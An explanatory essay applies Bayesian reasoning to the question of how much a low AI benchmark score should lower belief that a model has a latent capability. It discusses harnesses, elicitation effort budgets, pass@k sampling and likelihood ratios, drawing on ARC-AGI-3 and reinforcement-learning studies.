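# How much a low AI benchmark score should lower belief in latent capability

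## What a low benchmark score can mean

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked in a fixed way. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had already solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple two-dimensional puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the result puzzled the model's makers, who wondered whether such games were unusually hard for it or something else explained the score.

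Almost any low score has two possible explanations. The model may lack the skill, or it may have the skill in latent form, meaning that the released model does not show it by default but would after a modest amount of extra work. High scores can also mislead, for example when test questions leak into training data, but this ambiguity is particular to low scores.

### What goes into a score

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised test or metric for evaluating and comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. The score is often the share of tasks passed, but some benchmarks weight tasks or deduct points for slowness, so a score of 50% doesn't always mean the system passed half the tasks.

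On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. It has no memory between calls, and it stops after one answer. Before it can play a game or repair a program, someone has to write a harness, the software that controls what the model sees, remembers and can do during a test. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reserves "harness" for the loop that calls the model and carries out its actions, and uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats those two words as synonyms and adds an "evaluation harness", which assigns the tasks and grades the results. A broad definition that covers all these parts is the useful one for interpreting scores, because a fault in any of them can lower the score.

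Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are two kinds of training that change a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning trains an existing model on additional data, to suit it to a particular task or make it more useful in general. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule rewards good attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. For programming, the reward might depend on whether the code passes its tests. Developers choose which tasks to train on, so a model can get a lot of practice in one field and very little in another.

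Elicitation is work done at test time to get a model to show its best performance, through better prompts, tools or settings, without changing its weights. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that without elicitation, evaluators may underestimate capabilities that a model has but does not display under default settings. The effect can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, cites 2024 work by the evaluation group METR in which changing the elicitation moved results on certain tasks much more than changing the model version did. The Network's definition of elicitation covers both "unlocking" and "enhancing" abilities, which is a problem because a sufficiently elaborate prompt can give the system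 a skill that the model never had.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation for a low score is that the model lacks the skill. If a tester asks a model to translate from a language that appears nowhere in its training data, no rewording of the request will supply the vocabulary. Real cases are less clear. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the puzzle games, reports that Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a game code-named BP35, both without a special harness and with one that researchers had handcrafted while looking at three other games. Failing under both conditions is better evidence that the skill is absent than failing under one, but it is still not very strong, since a harness full of strategies for other games may have been the wrong help.

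A model can also have a skill that its training never taught it to use in the test's format. On a variant of another game, TR87, the same model went from 0.0% to 97.1% with the same handcrafted harness. The foundation concluded that the model could already perceive the frames and give commands, but had lacked a strategy. Chain-of-thought prompting is an older example. In 2022, researchers discovered that a model reasons better when it writes out intermediate steps before answering. People outside OpenAI first used this technique with GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into o1. GPT-3 could already benefit from working in steps, but it did not do so unprompted.

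It is unclear how much of that 97.1% reflects Opus 4.6's ability and how much reflects the work of the people who wrote the strategy. The foundation keeps handcrafted harnesses off its official leaderboard for this reason. Its co-founder François Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, accepts general-purpose settings that are open to every customer and rejects anything made for the benchmark. That rule is sensible for a leaderboard, but a forecaster may want a looser one, because users and developers can write strategies too.

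In other cases the test setup suppresses a skill that the model would otherwise show. CORE-Bench asks AI agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. On its hardest version, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 42.22% with the benchmark's own harness and 77.78% with Anthropic's coding harness, according to the Princeton leaderboard pages *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code*, respectively. Some of the remaining failures were the benchmark's fault. The grader had rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", and some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. Anthropic puts the score at 95% with a freer harness and the errors fixed. The leaderboard's maintainers have since declared the benchmark solved on their page for *CORE-Bench Hard*. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, mention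 agents that fail for more trivial reasons, such as meeting a CAPTCHA, hitting a rate limit or getting stuck on a brittle button. The 7.8% on the puzzle games was also at least partly due to the test setup, since the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move.

A bad setup does not explain every low score. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a researcher ran Opus 4.5 with Anthropic's coding harness and GPT-5 with OpenAI's equivalent on METR's own suite of tasks. Neither harness outperformed METR's default ones. So the same model in the same family of harness gained about 36 points on one benchmark and showed no apparent gain on another. Blaming a low score on the setup therefore requires evidence that the setup was bad in that particular test.

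Finally, the metric may give little credit for partial or slow success. ARC-AGI-3 divides the number of moves a human baseline needed by the number the model needed, then squares the result. If the human took 10 moves and the model took 20, the model earns 25% for that level. At 50 moves it earns 4%, and the official runs stop at about that point, so anything slower earns nothing. A model that solved every level of every game with 3.6 times the human number of moves would score about 7.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 7.8%, but not by solving every level slowly, since OpenAI notes that no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved anything past the first level of one of the games. The percentage is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires the record of play.

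Pass-or-fail marking has a similar effect on long tasks. Suppose a task has 30 steps, any wrong step ruins the whole task, and, for simplicity, the steps succeed or fail independently. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task in about 4% of its attempts. At 97% per step, it completes the task in about 40%. An agent that scores 4% can therefore be close to useful, which is one reason Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components.

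A low score often has several of these causes at once. Only the absence of the skill is direct evidence against latent capability. A model can still have latent capability if it doesn't use a skill it has, if the test setup suppresses the skill, or if the metric gives too little credit, as long as modest work would fix the problem.

### How far belief should move

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a belief in the light of evidence. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

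posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a visitor thinks a neighbour is twice as likely to be at home as out. The prior odds are 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. The visitor rings the bell and nobody answers. If the bell is loud, a neighbour at home would fail to answer only 1 time in 10, whereas nobody would ever answer at an empty house. The likelihood ratio is 1/10, so the posterior odds are 2 × 1/10, or 1 to 5, and the probability that the neighbour is at home falls to about 17%. If the bell is so faint that someone at home would miss it half the time, the likelihood ratio is 1/2, the posterior odds are 1 to 1, and the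 probability falls only to 50%. If the bell is disconnected, nobody would answer either way, so the probability stays at about 67%.

A benchmark is the bell, and a low score is the silence. The hypothesis is that the capability is latent in the model, and the likelihood ratio depends on how often a model with the latent capability would have scored low regardless. This gives the claim to be tested: **the more probable a low score was anyway, the less it should move belief.**

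A forecaster's belief before a test must equal the average of the beliefs they would hold after a high score and after a low one, weighted by the probability of each score. A low score therefore cannot lower the probability of a latent capability by more percentage points than the forecaster assigned to a high score. For example, a forecaster who gives a model a 30% chance of having a latent capability and a 5% chance of scoring high cannot consistently lower the first estimate below about 26% after a low score.

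The other part is empirical and could turn out wrong. It is that low scores are common among models with the latent skill, and that an outsider can tell in advance where they will be common. The main sign may be how hard the developers have worked on the domain. If they have trained a model intensively on similar tasks, a skill within its reach should usually show by default, so a low score should lower belief in the skill a lot. In a domain they have ignored, a low score is roughly what one would expect whether or not the model has the skill. It would count against the claim if modest work hardly ever raised low scores, or raised them just as often in heavily trained domains as in neglected ones.

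An obvious way to abuse the claim is to decide after every disappointing result that it was to be expected. The remedy is to write down beforehand how likely a low score would be if the system had the capability, and how likely if it didn't. Doing that requires knowing how the test was run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for evaluation reports to document the system version, the environment, the elicitation procedure and the success criteria. Without those details, a reader can only guess how likely the test was to reveal the capability if it was there.

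### Who needs the answer

People can misread a low benchmark score by concluding that a latent capability is absent (a miss) or by inferring one that the model lacks (a false alarm).

For safety evaluators, who test whether a model could help with something like a cyberattack or a biological weapon, a miss is usually far worse than a false alarm. After a miss, the developer may release the model without the safeguards it needs, while a false alarm leads to further testing and perhaps some unnecessary restrictions. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, precautions are worth taking whenever the probability of the capability exceeds 10%, so even the 17% left after a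 loud bell would not justify dropping them.

The choice is less clear for policymakers. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. Kapoor and colleagues stress that institutions need time to adapt, and want evaluations to show what agents can do under favourable conditions before the capability is widespread. Missing a real capability is the worse error when the possible harm is severe and the response takes years to build, while a false alarm is worse when it would lead to a rule that is hard to repeal and addresses only a minor harm.

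Accuracy scoring penalizes forecasters equally for overestimating and underestimating latent capability, and most for being confident in the wrong direction. In March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Later that year, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that this newer model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves. A forecaster who treated the March scores as a lasting limit would have done badly. But because the higher scores came from a new model, they don't settle whether the March models had the skill latently.

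## Deciding what counts as a latent capability

Whether the models of March 2026 had a latent skill at puzzle games depends on how much extra work one allows. With none, they failed. With unlimited work the question becomes trivial, since the ARC Prize Foundation has itself released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves that humans made. The claim needs an effort budget, meaning a stated amount and kind of extra work, and a forecaster can write it as a template:

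> These released weights would score at least T on this test after effort E.

"These released weights" excludes later versions of the model. T is the score that counts as having the skill. "This test" must specify the exact set of tasks, because ARC-AGI-3's public games are easier than its private ones. E covers time, money, what people may change and what they may know, and it must exclude giving the model the answers.

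### One model at three budgets

Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the 55 semi-private games, which the foundation keeps from the public and uses to test commercial models. Let T be 50%.

Suppose first that E is one day spent on settings and prompts. The score would have to rise a hundredfold from 0.5%. Changing two settings later tripled OpenAI's scores on the same benchmark, but tripling 0.5% gives only 1.5%. A prior of 2% seems generous.

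Now let E be a month in which three engineers build a harness after seeing only the 25 public games. The handcrafted harness that let Opus 4.6 master one game did not help it on another, so the result would depend on how many of the hidden games suited the engineers' strategies. The foundation deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones. My estimate is perhaps 15%.

Finally, let E be $10 million of reinforcement learning on computer-generated games in the same style. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened with the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. A model can generate millions of new tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. As evidence, the paper cites a Google model whose reasoning matched numbers to colours exactly as ARC tasks do, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the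 colours. A prior of 70% would be reasonable.

These figures are judgements, and another forecaster might double or halve the middle one. But the sensible prior ranges from 2% to 70% even though the model, the test and the low score are the same in all three cases. Two people who disagree about whether Opus 4.6 "really" has the skill may just be assuming different budgets.

### The ladder of effort

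The table lists the main kinds of effort, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The costs are order-of-magnitude guesses for a large commercial model and exclude rerunning the test.

| Effort | What it changes | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Reasoning length, memory between calls, number of attempts | Minutes to hours of work |
| Prompts | Instructions and worked examples in the input | Hours to days |
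| General harness | Tools, memory and control loop, usable for many tasks | Almost nothing if one exists, weeks if not |
| Harness built for the task | Strategies and tools that people devise for this test | Weeks to months of skilled work |
| Light fine-tuning | The weights, slightly, using a few to a few thousand examples | Tens to thousands of dollars, plus the examples |
| Large-scale reinforcement learning | The weights, substantially, through practice on many graded tasks | Hundreds of thousands to many millions of dollars |
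| New model | All of the weights | Tens of millions of dollars or far more, and months of work |

Rerunning the test can cost more than making the change. A full ARC-AGI-3 run on a frontier model costs tens of thousands of dollars, while switching on a setting costs nothing. The order isn't strict either. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Such light fine-tuning may well take less work than building a good harness. Large-scale reinforcement learning is expensive partly because someone has to collect domain knowledge and build verifiers, the programs that check whether an attempt succeeded.

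How much work counts as "modest" depends on the decision. A safety evaluator should allow whatever a plausible attacker would have the resources to do, which includes fine-tuning if the model's weights are public. A forecaster should allow the amount of work that users or developers might plausibly do. A reasonable default is to allow everything up to light fine-tuning and exclude large-scale reinforcement learning.

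A new model doesn't fit the template at all, because its weights are different. "Could this model do it?" and "will some model do it soon?" are separate questions, and the answers come apart in both directions. GPT-6 Astra soon played the puzzle games well, but Opus 4.6 may still have lacked the skill at any modest budget. Conversely, a skill can sit unused in a released model because nobody bothers to look for it. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, note that people have elicited latent capabilities from models, sometimes long after release. This is also a reason to limit E to methods known at a stated date. Otherwise nobody could ever reject the hypothesis, since someone might always invent a better method next year. (Forecasts about later models need other evidence, such as the rate of progress.)

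### Revealed or taught

If a model passes a test only after training, the training may have revealed a skill or taught one. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the network's internal activity while it runs) can bring it out, and as absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Under this definition, a skill that needs only ten training examples counts as absent. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, agree that fine-tuning strictly speaking produces a different model, but they say that if very little computation is enough, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. Their approach seems closer to what a forecaster needs, and it treats latent capability as a matter of degree.

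Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, put a number on "how much". Their measure relies on the loss, which is the number of bits needed to encode the right answer given the model's predictions. A yes-or-no answer costs 1 bit if the model gives both options equal odds, and almost nothing if it is confident and correct. Excess description length adds up, over the training examples, how much worse the model did on each one before training on it than the finished model does on fresh examples:

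EDL = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − final test loss)

Two models might both start with a loss of 1 bit per question and finish at 0.1 bits after 1,000 training examples. If the first drops to 0.1 after only 10 examples, it absorbs about 10 × 0.9 = 9 bits. If the second improves steadily throughout, its average loss is 0.55 bits, which is 0.45 bits above its final loss, so it absorbs about 1,000 × 0.45 = 450 bits. Although their starting and final scores are the same, training probably revealed the skill in the first model and taught it to the second. *Bits That Count* reports that when training elicits a capability, a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large fraction of a model's maximum performance.

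Improvement after training on only a few examples doesn't prove that a capability was latent. Donoway and colleagues point out that learning the answer format produces quick early gains unrelated to capability, and that one example can sometimes remove much of the uncertainty about the underlying rule. So a model could in principle learn a simple new rule from very little data.

Another test is whether the gains reach unseen tasks. If 20 examples of one kind of puzzle raise scores on several other kinds, the examples can't have contained most of the skill. Training probably supplied the skill if it took a million examples and scores rose only on near copies of them. Broad gains from a lot of training are harder to interpret, because successful teaching would also produce them. For example, *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) reports that training a model on a more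 general version of a maths task improved its results on unseen competition problems from 2025 and 2026. The paper describes this both as capability expansion and as eliciting a capability that was already dormant in the model.

### Looking for the answer among many samples

The most common test is to ask the untrained model the same question many times and see whether the right answer ever appears. Researchers call the share of questions with at least one success in k attempts pass@k. *What Broke & Why* (2026) treats pass@1 as a measure of reliability and pass@k as a measure of coverage, and recommends estimating both from one large batch. For a question with c correct answers in n samples, the estimate is

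pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

The two measures can differ greatly. A model with a 1% chance of answering correctly on each attempt will succeed at least once in 200 attempts about 87% of the time. But on a four-option question, 200 random guesses will also almost certainly include the right answer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) addresses this by setting two thresholds on the probability of success. Tasks below the lower threshold, which is tiny, count as effectively impossible for the model, and tasks above the higher one count as reliably solvable. Tasks in between form the frontier of learning.

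In *Reachability Is Not Realization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what training changes by repeatedly sampling models' answers to the same questions before and after it. They call a question realized if the model answers it correctly in its default mode, and reachable if a search finds the correct answer within a fixed budget, here a set number of samples. The share of realized questions is the deployed score, and the share of reachable ones is the ceiling. The results below are for DART-Math, a set of mathematics problems, with 200 samples per question for the Qwen models and 64 for OLMo.

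| Model and training | Deployed score | Reachable ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 55.0% → 69.7% | 96.0% → 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reinforcement learning (SimpleRL) | 68.3% → 80.3% | 94.0% → 93.3% |
| OLMo, reinforcement learning on maths only | 12.7% → 25.3% | 74.0% → 60.7% |
| OLMo, fine-tuning on worked reasoning | 12.7% → 62.0% | 74.0% → 82.0% |

In five of the study's six matched comparisons, the deployed score rose while the ceiling stayed flat or fell. In the four cleanest comparisons, the base model could already reach every newly realized answer. The DAPO model lost 40 reachable questions out of 300, and in a smaller rerun, doubling the number of samples didn't bring its ceiling back up. Training mostly promoted answers that were already common. Among questions the base model got right in more than 35% of samples but not by default, 85% to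 92% became realized.

This is fairly direct evidence that a low default score can hide a skill. OLMo scored only 12.7%, but for 74% of the questions at least one of 64 attempts was right. When Li and colleagues gave the trained model the base model's prompt format, it still produced only 41% to 50% of the newly realized answers they were tracking, so part of the gain was only a matter of formatting.

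However, a correct answer among a model's samples is useful only if there is a way to pick it out. On grade-school maths problems, eight samples from Llama-3.1-8B included a correct answer 44.7% of the time, but taking the most common answer scored only 18.7%. A budget of 200 attempts may be worth a lot in programming or formal proof, where a checker can easily find the right answer, but almost nothing where no checker exists. The template should therefore specify how the final answer is chosen.

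The models in these comparisons are small by 2026 standards and the tasks are mostly school-style maths, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning only ever reveals existing capabilities. The fine-tuned OLMo did solve some questions that were out of reach before. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides a strong counterexample from one family of synthetic puzzles. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of them completely in 128 attempts each, but after staged reinforcement learning it solved all of the held-out ones. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, 2026) found that reinforcement learning expanded what agents could reach when they had to gather information in several dependent steps, but only made them more reliable on simpler tasks.

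*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, estimates that about two-thirds of its maths and coding studies mainly emphasise single-attempt gains, while about one-third report a wider range of problems the model can solve at all. New abilities appeared most reliably when success was easy to check, partial progress earned credit, and the base model was neither near-random nor near-perfect. *RLVP* (2026) shows why the base model's starting ability matters. On a software-repair task, the model made no partial progress in many attempts, so rewarding partial progress gave the training nothing to reinforce. Running a few attempts before training would have revealed this.

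Even zero successes in 128 attempts is compatible with a success rate of one in a thousand. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) notes that when a new behaviour appears after training, researchers usually can't tell whether it was absent before, rare, or already present in the pretraining data. The template doesn't require them to, because if E includes 50 training examples and the model then reaches T, the hypothesis is true whether those examples revealed the skill or taught it. The distinction still helps in setting the prior. Donoway and colleagues observe that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent skill, whereas teaching one requires more information and the amount is easier to predict.

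### What it means to have a capability

Long before language models, psychologists distinguished competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machines. Babies' poor motor control makes them drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at puppet shows in which objects float unsupported, which suggests that they expect the objects to fall. Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm that competence is missing. Chimpanzees can't produce English sounds, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among humans and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

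The comparison with Nim is useful because experimenters spent years teaching him sign language. His failure after that much teaching is much stronger evidence about chimpanzees' linguistic ability than their failure to speak English. However, Firestone's distinction does not establish how much help a test should provide before a failure counts as evidence against a capability.

Harding and Sharadin give a more exact account, on which a model can do X if there are some background conditions (prompts, sampling settings, scaffolding) in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries" to do X. They use "tries" in a thin sense, meaning that the best explanation of the output is that it is aimed at X. One way to check this is to vary the input. If a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34, the model's answer of 57 is correct, but the model isn't adding, because it would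 still answer 57 if 23 were changed to 24. The harness that replays human moves fails the same check, because a small change to a level would break it.

The conditional also separates failed attempts from non-attempts. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests might score zero on a test of hazardous knowledge and still have the ability. Harding and Sharadin would discard the refusals and look at the remaining answers, though a small number of answers would be weak evidence. For forecasting, the weak point is the phrase "some background conditions", which would allow even a prompt that took ten years to find, so the effort budget limits the search.

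Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, would object to this whole approach. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and practice. Developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone is little evidence of intelligence. On this view, needing special preparation is itself a shortcoming. The official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard is based on this reasoning and compares a model to a person who arrives at the testing centre without ever having seen the games.

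*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark built on Chollet's definition may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. But even if Chollet is right about intelligence, he is answering a different question from the one in the template. A company deciding whether to automate a task may not care how much preparation the model needed, as long as the company can afford it. Opus 4.6's success with the handcrafted harness is consistent with both views. The weights could play one of the games with help, but needing so much help counts against the model's general intelligence.

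## Working out the likelihood ratio

Once a forecaster has chosen T and E, interpreting a low score takes two probabilities. The sensitivity, s, is the probability that the test, as run, would have given a high score if the capability were latent. The false-positive rate, f, is the probability of a high score if it were not. Here "high" means T or above, and anything else is low. A model with the latent capability therefore scores low with probability 1 − s, a model without it scores low with probability 1 − f, and the likelihood ratio is

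LR(low) = (1 − s) / (1 − f)

For a high score the ratio is s / f.

The hypothesis has to include skills that show by default, even though these aren't strictly latent, because nobody knows before the test whether a skill will show. If a default run then scores low, almost all of the hypothesis's remaining probability is on strictly latent capabilities.

Doctors use the same formula to interpret a negative test result. *Questioning the "SPIN and SNOUT" rule in clinical testing* gives it as one minus the sensitivity, divided by the specificity (1 − f), and notes that it doesn't depend on how common the disease is. Likewise, forecasters who start from different priors can still agree on the ratio. When f is small, the ratio is almost 1 − s, so interpreting a low score depends mostly on estimating the sensitivity.

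### Building the sensitivity from its parts

A latent skill can fail to produce a high score for several reasons. Let h be the chance that the setup blocks it, for instance by discarding the model's reasoning between moves. If the setup doesn't block it, let a be the chance that developer effort has already made the skill show. If developer effort hasn't, let e be the chance that the tester's elicitation brings it out anyway. Then

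s = (1 − h)(a + (1 − a)e)

Imagine 100 models that all have the latent skill, with h = 0.5, a = 0.8 and e = 0.5. The setup blocks 50 of them. Of the other 50, 40 show the skill because of their developers' work, and elicitation brings it out in 5 of the remaining 10. In total 45 models score high, so s = 0.45.

The three chances don't have to be independent, because each applies only to the cases left over from the previous step. Developer effort and elicitation can substitute for each other, but neither can make up for a setup that blocks everything. Evidence about a comes from what the developers trained the model on, and evidence about e and h comes from how the testers ran the test.

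The formula ignores the chance that a model with the latent skill scores well through luck or a lenient grader even when the skill doesn't show. Including that chance would change the results below by at most about one percentage point at f = 0.02, but it matters more at higher values of f. A forecaster who estimates s to be lower than f has made a mistake, since any shortcut open to a model without the skill is normally open to a model with it.

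### The same low score in two domains

All the numbers in this table are illustrative. They start from a prior of 50% and use f = 0.02.

| Domain and test | h | a | e | s | Ratio for a low score | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, weak elicitation | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 48% |
| Untargeted, good elicitation | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 33% |
| Targeted, good elicitation | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9% |
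| Targeted, good elicitation, setup blocks half of cases | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 36% |

A low score lowers belief by 41 percentage points in the targeted domain with good elicitation, but by two points in the untargeted domain with weak elicitation. About 27 independent low scores from the untargeted domain would lower belief as much as one from the targeted domain.

*Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* gives rough guidelines for interpreting such ratios in medicine. A ratio between 0.5 and 1 indicates a minimal decrease in the likelihood of disease, 0.2 to 0.5 a small one, 0.1 to 0.2 a moderate one, and anything lower a large and often conclusive one. By these guidelines, 0.92 is minimal and 0.10 is close to the border between moderate and large. The posterior also depends on the prior, which should reflect the model's general ability.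 A low score lowers a prior of 80% to 79% in the neglected domain and to 29% in the targeted domain. It lowers a prior of 20% to 19% and about 2.5%, respectively.

The second row of the table shows that failures in neglected domains are uninformative only when testers also made little effort at elicitation. If testers worked hard, a low score is some evidence against latent capability, even though the developers did nothing.

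The last row shows how much a bad setup can matter. An h of 0.5 may sound high, but the September results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra include something like it. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort. With the standard harness, three of the six scores were below 50%, the lowest being 17.5%. With the harness that preserved reasoning between moves, all six were above 96%. A forecaster who had set T at 50% and seen one standard run, at a level of effort picked at random, would have had an even chance of seeing a low score from a model that could play nearly perfectly. (This is one model on one benchmark, so it says little about how often setups block skills in general.)

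### Fossils and fishing nets

A low score lowers the probability of the capability whenever s is greater than f, so the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false if taken literally. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, describes Elliott Sober's charitable reading of the slogan, that absence of evidence is typically not very much evidence of absence.

Fossils illustrate how the likelihood ratio of a failed search depends on how likely the search was to succeed. If two living species share an ancestor, intermediate forms may once have existed, but very few animals leave fossils. Suppose there was only a 5% chance that anyone would have found an intermediate by now if it existed, and no chance if it didn't. The failure to find one then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95, which is very weak evidence that none existed. If palaeontologists had spent decades digging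 in the right rocks, with an 80% chance of finding an intermediate if it existed, the same failure would have a ratio of 0.2 and be much stronger evidence.

In the extreme case, the search could never have succeeded. The astrophysicist Arthur Eddington imagined someone who studies sea life using a net with a two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. The net would bring up no small fish whether or not the sea was full of them, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. The same is true of low benchmark scores if the harness stops every model from showing the skill, no matter how many models are tested.

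Most harnesses are better than that. *Discrimination-Conduciveness and Observation Selection Effects* treats the influence of the observation process as a matter of degree. It measures that influence by how much changing the process alters how well the possible observations discriminate between hypotheses. Improving a harness is one such change. In the table, removing the fault that blocks half of cases moves the ratio from 0.56 to 0.10, so a second low score, obtained with the improved harness, would give the forecaster substantial evidence that the first one didn't.

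### When neglect is itself evidence

The table treats the developers' choice of domain as unrelated to whether the skill is there, which is probably wrong. A team may run a small pilot and continue only if the results look promising. If so, developers' neglect of a domain is a weak sign that the skill is missing.

The strength of this sign depends on why developers choose the domains they do. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, current reasoning models can automate a domain if the base model knows enough about it and the domain provides exact feedback on correctness. The paper predicts that companies will invest first where they can assemble the data, computing power and labour, and where the return is positive. Of these factors, only the base model's knowledge gives much evidence about latent ability. A model may be skilled in a domain that is unprofitable or short of data, so the sign should be fairly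 weak.

Suppose developers target a domain with probability 0.6 when the skill is latent and 0.4 when it isn't. They then neglect it with probability 0.4 and 0.6 respectively, so learning of the neglect multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6. Starting from even odds, a low score in a domain that the forecaster knows developers have neglected gives

1 × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.90 / 0.98) ≈ 0.61

or a probability of 38%. Most of the fall comes from the neglect, which on its own takes the probability from 50% to 40%. The low score then takes it from 40% to 38%.

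A forecaster who doesn't know whether developers targeted the domain or neglected it should average the probability of a low score over both cases. A model with the latent skill scores low with probability 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.42. A model without it scores low with probability 0.98 either way. The likelihood ratio is 0.42/0.98, or about 0.43, and the posterior is 30%. This is lower than the 38% for known neglect because a latent skill would probably have attracted developers' attention and shown up in the score. If the forecaster knows that developers targeted the domain, the posterior is 13%.

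Averaging the posteriors is an easy mistake to make. Suppose the domain has a 50% chance of having been targeted, independent of the skill. The posteriors in the table for the two domains are 48% and 9%, which average about 29%, but the correct answer is 34%. The 48% deserves more weight because the low score is itself evidence that the domain was neglected. Another mistake is to count neglect twice. If the prior already accounts for the fact that nobody has trained models for this domain, perhaps because the forecaster looked at scores in other neglected domains, only the 0.92 still applies.

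Neglect can also raise the probability of latent capability. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, on the use of hospital laboratory data in research, lists reasons why a test result might be missing. A doctor might skip a test for CRP, a blood marker of inflammation, because the patient has no fever, and the value would most likely be normal. But a doctor might also skip a test for shingles antibodies because the patient plainly has shingles, and that value would most likely be abnormal. Similarly, developers might neglect a domain because they expect the skill to transfer from domains they already train on. If that were the main reason, and the 0.6 and 0.4 were swapped, a low score in a neglected domain would leave the probability at 58%, higher than the prior. A forecaster who has no idea why developers neglected the domain should leave neglect out of the calculation.

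### Does this excuse every failure?

A sceptic might complain that the argument can defend any belief in a hidden skill. When a model fails, the believer blames neglect or a poor harness, and when it succeeds, the believer claims to have been right. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* describes an old example of this reasoning. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, wrote in 1631 that courts took a bad life as proof of a woman's guilt, but also took a good life as proof, because witches try to appear virtuous. If she was afraid in prison, she was guilty, and if she wasn't, she was pretending to be brave. Someone who watched a single trial would have heard only half of each argument, but Spee had seen enough trials to notice that every observation led to the same verdict.

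Bayes' rule doesn't allow this, because the posteriors must average to the prior. In the untargeted domain with weak elicitation, s is 0.10 and f is 0.02. A high score has a ratio of 5 and raises belief from 50% to 83%. The overall probability of a high score is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 6%, and the average comes out right:

0.06 × 83% + 0.94 × 48% ≈ 50%

A forecaster who says that a low score hardly counts is also saying that a high score is very unlikely, and must accept a large increase in belief if one arrives. Anyone can also check the forecaster's figures against results. Someone who applies these figures to 50 neglected benchmarks expects about three high scores. If there are 15, either the sensitivity was higher than they claimed or the prior was too low, and they should reconsider the low scores they discounted.

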